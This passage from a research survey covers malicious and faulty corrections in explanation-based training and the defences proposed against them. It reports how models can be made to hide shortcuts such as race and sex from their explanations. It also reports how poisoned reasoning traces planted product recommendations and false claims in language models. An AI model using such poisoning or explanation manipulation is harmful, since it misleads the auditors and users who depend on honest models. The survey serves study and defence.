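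The deception did not always work so well. In a sentiment task, the penalty reduced the recurrent network's attention to the relevant text from 77.7% to 0.04%, but its accuracy also fell, from 76.9% to 60.6%. BERT kept an accuracy of about 90% with almost no measured attention on the same text. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to stay accurate while reducing their measured attention.

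Image networks can also be trained to give misleading explanations. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three networks with the usual prediction loss plus a term for the explanation. One version of this term was the squared difference between the importance map and a mask, as in the reward method of Friedrich and colleagues. The maps then highlighted the edges of a picture whatever it showed, even for pictures that were not in the training data. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about 2%. Training against one explanation method often made the explanations from other methods misleading too.

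In another example from Heo, Joo and Moon, which uses income data, a network's explanation initially showed that it relied heavily on race and sex. After manipulation, the explanation no longer showed this, although accuracy was essentially unchanged. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) later applied similar fine-tuning to methods that explain what the internal parts of a network do.

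In both 2019 experiments, the people who trained the model also chose the explanation loss, its weight and the features to hide, so neither experiment is an attack through corrections. Pruthi and colleagues also selected the version of each model that hid the words best while staying within 2% of the original accuracy. Someone who only submits masks doesn't have that control. But the losses are similar enough to those used in XIL that an honest developer might get a similar result by training on that person's masks.

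The 2026 experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues support this concern. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square, a background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. All the masks were correct. One method penalised importance outside the garment, like RRR, and another rewarded maps that matched the garment. These methods raised the share of importance on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on shifted data by no more than 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the garment raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

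Correct masks therefore changed the explanations much more than they changed the model's behaviour. This would help an attacker who wants to hide a shortcut but hinder one who wants to lower accuracy or steer the model, since malicious masks might also change its behaviour only slightly.

Auditors can reduce the risk by using a different explanation method from the one used in training. Dembinsky and colleagues trained with input gradients, and the improvement was weaker and less consistent when they used LIME or other gradient-free methods. A more direct test is to edit the input, for example by replacing "she" with "he", and check whether the prediction changes.

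People don't always act on accurate explanations. In a study reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants saw explanations that highlighted the background a model was wrongly using. They were unsure whether the model was reliable, but did not reject it outright.

The table compares the two attacks. None of the entries for corrections comes from a direct attack on an XIL model.

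| | Label poisoning | Malicious corrections | Basis for the entry on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | Possible | Probably possible | Experiments with enlarged masks and random corrections |
| Promote a feature that already predicts the labels | Possible | Probably possible | Waterbirds experiment and linear model |
| Promote a feature that does not predict the labels | Possible | Not with RRR, but possible with a squared-distance reward | Linear model |
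| Hide a feature from explanations | No direct control | Probably possible, even with correct masks | Experiments in which the attacker controlled training |
| Visible sign in the data | A wrong answer | A doubtful region, or nothing | Reasoning, and the argument of Lai and colleagues |
| Number needed | Depends on the size of the dataset | Depends on λ and the number of honest corrections | Linear model |
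| Useful checks | Second annotator, hard-to-fit examples, shifted test data | Shifted test data, retraining without a contributor, edited inputs | Reasoning |

### Poisoned written reasoning

The closest demonstration of an attack that changes only the explanations comes from language models. An attacker can alter the reasoning traces in their training data and leave the questions and correct answers intact.

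Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tried to make a 32-billion-parameter model solve the wrong problem. They altered reasoning traces in the training data so that the reasoning began with one mathematical problem and then switched to another. With the largest number of altered traces, about 17% of the training data by their calculation, the trained model ended up on a different problem in 64% of its traces, but only 14% of its final answers were about the wrong problem. The share of such answers rose to 19% when the researchers also put a special marker at the start of the answers.

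The model's output sometimes included a discussion of the mismatch, but more often the model returned to the original problem when it began its answer. Foerster and colleagues suggest that the model learned to ignore the altered reasoning because the answers that followed it in training were always correct.

A few months later, in *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) had much more success with far fewer altered traces. They changed 10 of 1,000 examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the whole set. The altered examples were chemistry problems, but the attack targeted questions on topics absent from the training data. They tested each model on 100 such questions.

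| Intended effect | Topic of the test questions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend an invented textbook | Learning chemistry | 79% |
| Repeat a false idea about a chemical concept | Chemistry | 43% |
| Recommend a particular privacy product | Online privacy | 69% |
| Exaggerate what such products can do | Online privacy | 22% |

The textbook never appeared in answers to 100 questions on other subjects. The false ideas were harder to plant than the recommendations, probably because they conflicted with what the model had already learned. In a separate programming test with 200 altered traces among 20,000, the model used an unverified software library in 98% of its answers.

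The models also improved on standard tests. For example, when the traces promoted the privacy product, the score on one set of mathematics problems rose from 78% before any training on reasoning to 88% after training on the poisoned data. The gain therefore reflects the reasoning data as a whole, not the altered traces. A developer would still see a useful improvement and might keep the dataset.

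Further training on clean examples reduced the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. In a smaller model, training on examples of preferred and rejected mathematical reasoning reduced it from 60% to 51%, but also made the model worse at mathematics.

Language models were poor at separating poisoned examples from clean ones in both studies. Foerster and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to flag inconsistent examples. It flagged 63.8% of one poisoned set, but also 43.9% of the clean examples. Chaudhari and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the consistency of each trace. With a threshold that discarded 2% of the clean traces, it caught 4% of the altered ones. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

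The difference in success probably comes from what the correct answers covered. Foerster and colleagues tried to change the answers to kinds of problems that also had correct answers in the training data. Chaudhari and colleagues targeted questions that the training data did not answer, so the correct answers could do little to prevent the attack. The studies also used different models and amounts of poison, so this explanation is unproven.

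This attack resembles a malicious correction because it leaves the question and answer unchanged and relies on reasons being harder to check. But a written trace can introduce a new product or a false claim, while a mask can only point to parts of an existing input. The model also learns to reproduce the trace, whereas an RRR mask only penalises sensitivity to certain inputs. In these studies, the attacker prepared a dataset before training began rather than correcting an explanation the model had given.

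The results are therefore weak evidence about masks, but stronger evidence about systems in which users rewrite a language model's reasoning and developers train the model on the rewritten version.

### Whether malicious corrections are a separate threat

Correct labels prevent only some of the harm from malicious corrections, which is a reason to treat these corrections as a separate threat. Under RRR, correct labels stop an attacker from promoting a feature that predicts nothing, and correct answers seem to have protected most of the final answers in the 2025 experiment. But when two features are both predictive, such as the digit and the grey square in DecoyMNIST, labels don't determine which one the model uses. They also don't protect behaviour that the training examples don't cover, as the planted recommendations show.

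Another argument is that few systems accept corrections from strangers, which seems right for masks. In 2023, Sun and colleagues wrote that people had not yet tested explanation-based training methods in their own workflow. The obvious attacker is then a paid annotator or an insider, whom a developer can identify and remove.

Systems that learn from the public can attract abuse quickly. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes how malicious users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours. Tay learned from conversations, not from corrections to explanations, so this example shows only that malicious users exist.

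The argument is much weaker for written reasoning. Developers already download public collections of reasoning traces from strangers and train models on them. Chaudhari and colleagues report that one popular collection had about 76,000 downloads a month. An attacker could publish another such collection without an account on anyone's annotation system.

An attacker who can alter data also has easier options than malicious corrections. Someone who controls inputs and labels can plant a trigger and attach a false label to it, which is more direct than shifting a model's attention. The ordinary XIL loop asks the same user for labels and corrections, so a hostile user could submit both. An attacker who can submit only corrections is therefore useful to analyze but probably uncommon in practice.

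However, if someone else checks the labels, even an attacker with access to them may find it easier to falsify the explanations. A hospital may confirm diagnoses with laboratory tests, and a program can verify the answers to mathematics problems, but neither check covers the mask or the reasoning. Chaudhari and colleagues kept the answers correct for this reason.

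## Tests of methods built to tolerate faulty corrections

The defences tested on image networks target careless annotation, not sabotage. Some change the training loss so that the exact outline of a mask matters less. Others compare annotators or question the user before training on a correction. R4 belongs to neither group, because it compensates for unreliable gradients but still treats the mask as correct.

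### Rough outlines and missing regions

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *RES*, started from three problems with hand-drawn masks. People draw imprecise outlines, and they tend to stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, so they miss other relevant regions. The masks are also binary, whereas a model's importance map is graded.

In their method, *F* is 1 for pixels marked relevant and *C* is 1 for pixels marked irrelevant. RES adds the following to the prediction loss:

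$$\max\bigl\{0,\ \lVert(\hat M-(F-C))\circ S\rVert-\alpha\bigr\}\;+\;d\bigl(M\circ S,\ h(F,C)\circ S\bigr)$$

*M* is the model's importance map, and *M̂* is the same map with pixels above a threshold set to 1 and the rest set to −1. *S* is 1 for pixels marked either way and 0 for all others, and *d* is a distance.

- The function *h* blurs the marks, so marked pixels near an edge get intermediate targets. RES-G uses a fixed blur, and RES-L learns one during training.
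- *S* removes unmarked pixels from the loss, so the model can use a relevant region that the annotator overlooked.
- The threshold makes the graded map comparable with yes-or-no marks. The program picks the value that agrees with the most marked pixels.
- The first term is zero once the disagreement falls below the tolerance α.

The protection for overlooked regions works only if annotators can leave pixels unmarked. If the software treats everything outside an outline as irrelevant, *S* is 1 everywhere and training penalizes the model for using regions the annotator missed.

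Gao and colleagues collected masks for two sets of photographs, one of men and women and one of natural and urban scenes, and trained on 100 images from each. They compared RES with two earlier methods that assume the masks are correct. GRADIA minimises the absolute difference between the explanation map and the mask, and HAICS uses a cross-entropy loss. The table gives averages over five runs in 2022. Overlap is between the explanation and the human mask.

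| Method | Men/women, accuracy | Men/women, overlap | Scenes, accuracy | Scenes, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 68.4% | 13.7% | 93.4% | 38.6% |
| GRADIA | 70.0% | 16.7% | 95.0% | 39.6% |
| HAICS | 69.3% | 17.6% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| RES-G | 71.3% | 23.0% | 95.9% | 46.0% |
| RES-L | 70.4% | 23.6% | 95.5% | 44.6% |

RES was about one percentage point more accurate than GRADIA. The difference was clearer with only 10 or 20 training photographs of men and women, where RES did better than training on labels alone and GRADIA and HAICS did worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods overfitted to noise in the masks.

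This experiment used people's ordinary masks, with no added errors and no cleaner set for comparison, so it can't show how much of the gain came from tolerating mistakes. The tolerance α probably contributed little, because RES-L beat the labels-only model at every value tried, including zero, which allows no disagreement. The test photographs also came from the same sources as the training ones, so the results measure ordinary in-distribution accuracy. Gao and colleagues prove a generalisation theorem, but it concerns a combined loss that includes the faulty masks, so it doesn't bound the damage from those masks.

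RES would fail if a mask marked the wrong thing. With inverted masks on DecoyMNIST, for example, blurring their edges would change little, and the masks would disagree with a sound explanation by far more than α. The loss would then push the model towards relying on the decoy square.

### Comparing several annotators

A program can catch some wrong masks by comparing people. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *MAGI*, worked with medical scans that several annotators had marked, though not every annotator had marked every scan, and the masks carried no names. MAGI learns a profile of each annotator's habits, such as drawing generously or tightly. It matches anonymous masks to profiles and generates the masks that each annotator would probably have drawn on the remaining scans. The explanation loss is then a weighted sum over annotators:

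$$\sum_{u} w_u\,\lVert \hat E_u-M\rVert_1,\qquad \sum_u w_u=1$$

*Ê* is the generated mask for annotator *u*, and training adjusts the weights *w* along with the network.

Zhang and colleagues added random errors along the edges of the masks, so their experiment also tests RES under known noise. The table shows accuracy in 2023 at detecting pancreatic tumours and lung nodules.

| Method | Pancreas | Lung |
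|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GRADIA | 83.1% | 67.4% |
| Majority vote on each pixel | 88.8% | 67.4% |
| RES-G | 89.9% | 68.6% |
| MAGI | 90.0% | 69.0% |

On the pancreas scans, noisy edges alone pushed GRADIA below the labels-only model, while RES-G stayed almost 5 points above it. MAGI beat RES-G by 0.2 points on one dataset and 0.4 on the other, and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars. RES-G therefore provided most of the benefit without modelling each annotator.

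The weights are meant to favour careful annotators, but the weighted sum is smallest when all the weight goes to the annotator whose masks are closest to the model's current explanation. Suppose a model relies on a shortcut. Three honest annotators' masks are each at a distance of 0.3 from its explanation, and a fourth annotator's mask, which marks the shortcut, is at 0.1. Equal weights give a loss of 0.25, and giving all the weight to the fourth annotator reduces it to 0.1. The method could therefore learn to give no weight to the annotators who are right. Edge noise wouldn't reveal this problem, because all the masks in the experiment were in roughly the right place.

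A majority vote protects better against a single bad annotator, but not against a mistake that annotators share. Zhang and colleagues also measured the quality of the generated masks against the annotators' consensus, so a shared mistake would have counted as correct.

### Filling gaps in three-dimensional scans

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *DUE*, dealt with incomplete masks of another kind. A CT scan is a stack of slices, and doctors usually outline a tumour on only a few of them. DUE fills in the missing outlines and trusts its guesses according to how much they vary:

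1. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, draws the missing outlines between two annotated slices.
2. The program repeats this many times and calculates how much the results vary at each point.
3. A second, faster network learns to predict this variation.
4. The explanation loss gives less weight to points where the variation is high.

The fair comparison for DUE is with other three-dimensional networks, because RES, GRADIA and HAICS were given only the middle slice of each scan. On lung nodules, the AUC was 0.976 with labels alone, 0.966 with the doctors' masks used directly and 0.986 with DUE. On pancreatic tumours, with 20 training scans, the corresponding AUCs were 0.968, 0.965 and 0.996. Using the masks directly lowered the average slightly on both tasks, although the differences were within the variation between runs. The direct version lacked both DUE's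 filled-in slices and its weights, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

Guesses can agree closely and still be wrong. If a doctor outlines the wrong structure on two neighbouring slices, the diffusion model will connect the two outlines smoothly, with little variation between guesses, so the loss will give the result a high weight.

In both studies, the healthy pancreas scans came from one public collection and the scans with tumours from another. A network could partly separate the classes by differences between scanners or hospitals, and the same differences exist in the test scans. The accuracies on these scans could therefore partly reflect a shortcut that nobody masked.

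### Replacing the annotator

ALIGN, a recent successor presented in *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses no human masks. Instead, a small second network called a masker selects the parts of a picture that matter. Training alternates between the masker and the classifier. The masker learns to pick a compact region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the picture, while the rest of the picture is not. The classifier then learns to predict the label and to match its Grad-CAM map to the masker's region.

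Hong and colleagues also trained the classifier with two kinds of fixed mask. One came from Segment Anything (SAM), a general program that outlines objects without using any information about the task. The other was the brightness of each pixel, which is close to a nonsense correction. The table shows ordinary accuracy on eight sets of photographs, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras.

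| Photographs | No masks | SAM | Brightness | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.6% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| LabelMe | 80.3% | 77.7% | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| Caltech101 | 99.95% | 99.80% | 99.86% | 99.98% |
| SUN09 | 81.8% | 79.7% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Location 38 | 77.4% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 83.6% |
| Location 43 | 74.9% | 72.0% | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| Location 46 | 74.0% | 73.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
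| Location 100 | 88.4% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 90.5% |

Both kinds of fixed mask lowered average accuracy compared with training without masks, although Hong and colleagues write that both improved on it. SAM's masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight sets and by 0.7 points on average, while brightness masks lowered it on four sets and by 0.4 points on average. ALIGN raised average accuracy by 1.4 points. SAM's outlines look sensible but ignore the task, and they were no better as corrections than masks based on the image's brightness.

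ALIGN was also tested on shifted data, by training it on one set of everyday objects and testing it on each of the other three. It had the highest accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations but did worse than ordinary training in the other 4. Its average accuracy was 65.9%, against 64.6% for ordinary training. The fixed masks were not tested this way, so the damage they do under a shift is unknown.

ALIGN removes human knowledge along with human error, because its masker learns only from labels and the classifier. The masker therefore has no way to distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. On DecoyMNIST, the grey square would be an almost perfect choice for the masker, since it is compact and enough to predict the label. The masker would then train the classifier to rely on that shortcut.

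### Questioning the user

Another approach is to ask the user to reconsider. In skeptical learning, a program challenges an answer that it has reason to doubt. Researchers developed the idea for labels, and *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs* (2022) gives a simple measure of suspicion:

$$S(x)=\max_{y}\,p(y\mid x)-p(\tilde y\mid x)$$

The first term is the highest probability the model gives to any label, and the second is its probability for the user's label *ỹ*. If the model gives 0.8 to "home" and 0.1 to the user's answer, "university", the suspicion is 0.7. *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) describes a version in which the program offers the user the model's label and keeps the user's label if they refuse. Skeptical learning can therefore catch slips, but a user who is sincerely mistaken or hostile can refuse the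 model's label.

The model can also be wrong. *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* (2020) warns that an over-confident model may keep challenging users however reliable they have been, which overloads and alienates them. Its proposed method uses Gaussian processes, which become less certain about inputs far from the training examples.

Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues (2025), in *Help the machine to help you*, tested this method with students at the University of Trento over four weeks. Earlier evaluations had used simulated answers. In the first week, the students reported where they were every half hour through a phone app, and the model accepted every answer. In the next two weeks, the app sent the students all the answers the model had flagged as doubtful at 7 pm, to avoid constant interruptions. In the last week, the students marked which of the model's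 predictions were wrong. Bontempelli and colleagues see potential for reducing work and improving data, but they call the results preliminary and stress that the two goals were hard to balance. One weakness of the design is that any errors from the first week become part of the data the model later uses to judge new answers.

This study didn't involve explanations, and its measure of suspicion doesn't transfer to them directly, because good masks also contradict the model's explanation. It would make more sense to look for conflicts between corrections. CINCER, a 2021 method that Teso and colleagues include in their overview, uses training examples as explanations and lets the user correct the data behind a decision. A similar program for masks could show a user two pictures in which they had treated the same kind of object differently, and let them choose the correct mask. This would catch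 inconsistency, but not a mistake the user makes every time.

### Weighting corrections by certainty

A program could also ask users how sure they are and weight each correction's penalty by their confidence. This helps only if people are less sure when they are wrong. In the two-feature model with λ = 10, a half-and-half mix of correct and inverted masks gives a shifted accuracy of 71%. If users are unsure about the inverted masks, so that those masks count only a quarter as much, the accuracy rises to 82%. If they are unsure about the correct masks, it falls to 54%, the same as with no corrections.

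Users' stated certainty would probably be informative for blurred photographs, where people may know they are guessing. It would be misleading for the product reviews in which "problems" predicts a positive opinion, since most users would be sure the word is negative. A malicious user would always claim to be certain. The earliest version of skeptical learning did not rely on such claims. It estimated trust from the number of mistakes it had already caught, although *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes* calls this estimate crude.

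### Obeying the user or protecting what is known

Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, treat the question as one of logic. Belief change theory studies how to add new information to a set of beliefs that it may contradict. They represent a classifier by two sets of rules. One records how it classified known cases, and the other contains general explanations of its behaviour. A user's correction is a new rule, and Rago and Martinez propose three policies for handling it:

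- During development, a single developer is fixing the model, and the new rule takes priority over everything else.
- During evaluation, a small group gives feedback, and the program may change either the new rule or the existing ones.
- After deployment to many users, existing knowledge takes priority, and a new rule can mainly fill gaps.

Suppose a user adds the rule that reviews containing "problems" are negative, but the model classified 14 of the 20 stored reviews containing that word as positive. The first policy accepts the rule and changes those 14 cases. The last policy keeps them and might accept only a narrower rule, such as one that excludes reviews containing "no problems".

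Here, the narrower rule is better than the original. But Rago and Martinez warn that partial acceptance can introduce bias, for instance if the program applies a rule only to an ethnic minority when the user meant it for the whole population.

Giving priority to existing knowledge can also protect a shortcut. For a model trained on DecoyMNIST, one explanation might be that a nearly black square means 9. A user might correct this by adding the rule that a picture with the strokes of a 3 and a nearly black square is a 3. The new rule contradicts the explanation but none of the training images, because every 3 in training has a light grey square. A program that protects both the known cases and the explanations would reject or weaken the correction. Rago and Martinez also discuss protecting only the known cases, which could allow the program to accept it.

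The proposal is purely theoretical. The changes apply only to the rules, so a developer would still have to retrain the model. Under the proposal, the developer would decide when to retrain by measuring how far the rules and the model have diverged.

### The cost of ignoring feedback

Doubting users' corrections conflicts with a principle of interface design. Teso and colleagues repeat Kulesza and others' advice to always honour feedback, because users who see it disregarded may stop giving it. Other principles from the same list are to make changes easy to reverse, show users what effect their feedback had and avoid overwhelming them. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that these principles are in tension.

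RES and MAGI both reduce the influence of some marks without telling the annotator. A person who carefully outlines a watermark and sees no change in the next explanation can't know whether the program reduced the mask's influence or failed to learn from it. They may give up, or draw a larger mask to force a response, and over-broad masks are the most harmful kind in the experiments on damaged masks. Asking users about doubtful marks is more respectful than ignoring them, but every question takes effort to answer, and many will be unjustified if the model is over-confident.

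A program can act on feedback without giving every correction full influence at once. It could save the correction, apply it to a trial copy of the model and show the user what changed. If it rejects the correction, it can give a reason the user can dispute, such as a picture the trial copy gets wrong. This openness suits known annotators better than anonymous ones, since it would also help an attacker.

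### Reversing corrections and testing them first

Users of a program like EluciDebug can easily undo a correction by changing a word's weight back. To remove a bad mask's effect from a deep network without retraining from the start, the developer needs a record of who supplied each mask and a copy of the model saved before it was trained on that mask.

The developer can also use the trial copy to test corrections before accepting them, by training one copy with a batch of corrections and one without, then comparing the two on shifted data. Ordinary validation data are unsuitable because inverted corrections can raise scores on them. The shifted data should vary more than one suspected shortcut, in case a correction only moves the model from one shortcut to another.

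Such a test can rarely show whether a single mask helps. Suppose the two copies disagree about 50 of 1,000 test images. Even if the corrections were worthless, the copies' scores would typically differ by about 7 images, or 0.7 points, by chance, so only a gain above roughly 1.4 points would be convincing. Differences between training runs add more noise. Testing all the masks from one contributor together is therefore more practical. If 20 worthless batches are tested against this threshold, there is a 37% chance that at least one will pass, so the developer needs a second shifted test set for the final model.

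There is little direct evidence of how much either safeguard helps. DeepFuse, which trains with RES, shows developers the model's accuracy and explanations before and after a correction. Sun and colleagues evaluated the program as a whole, so their results don't isolate the benefit of this comparison. Teso and colleagues present reversibility as a design principle but don't measure its effect. The clearest support is Sabato's guarantee for a learner that deletes bad rules, but it doesn't cover deep networks.
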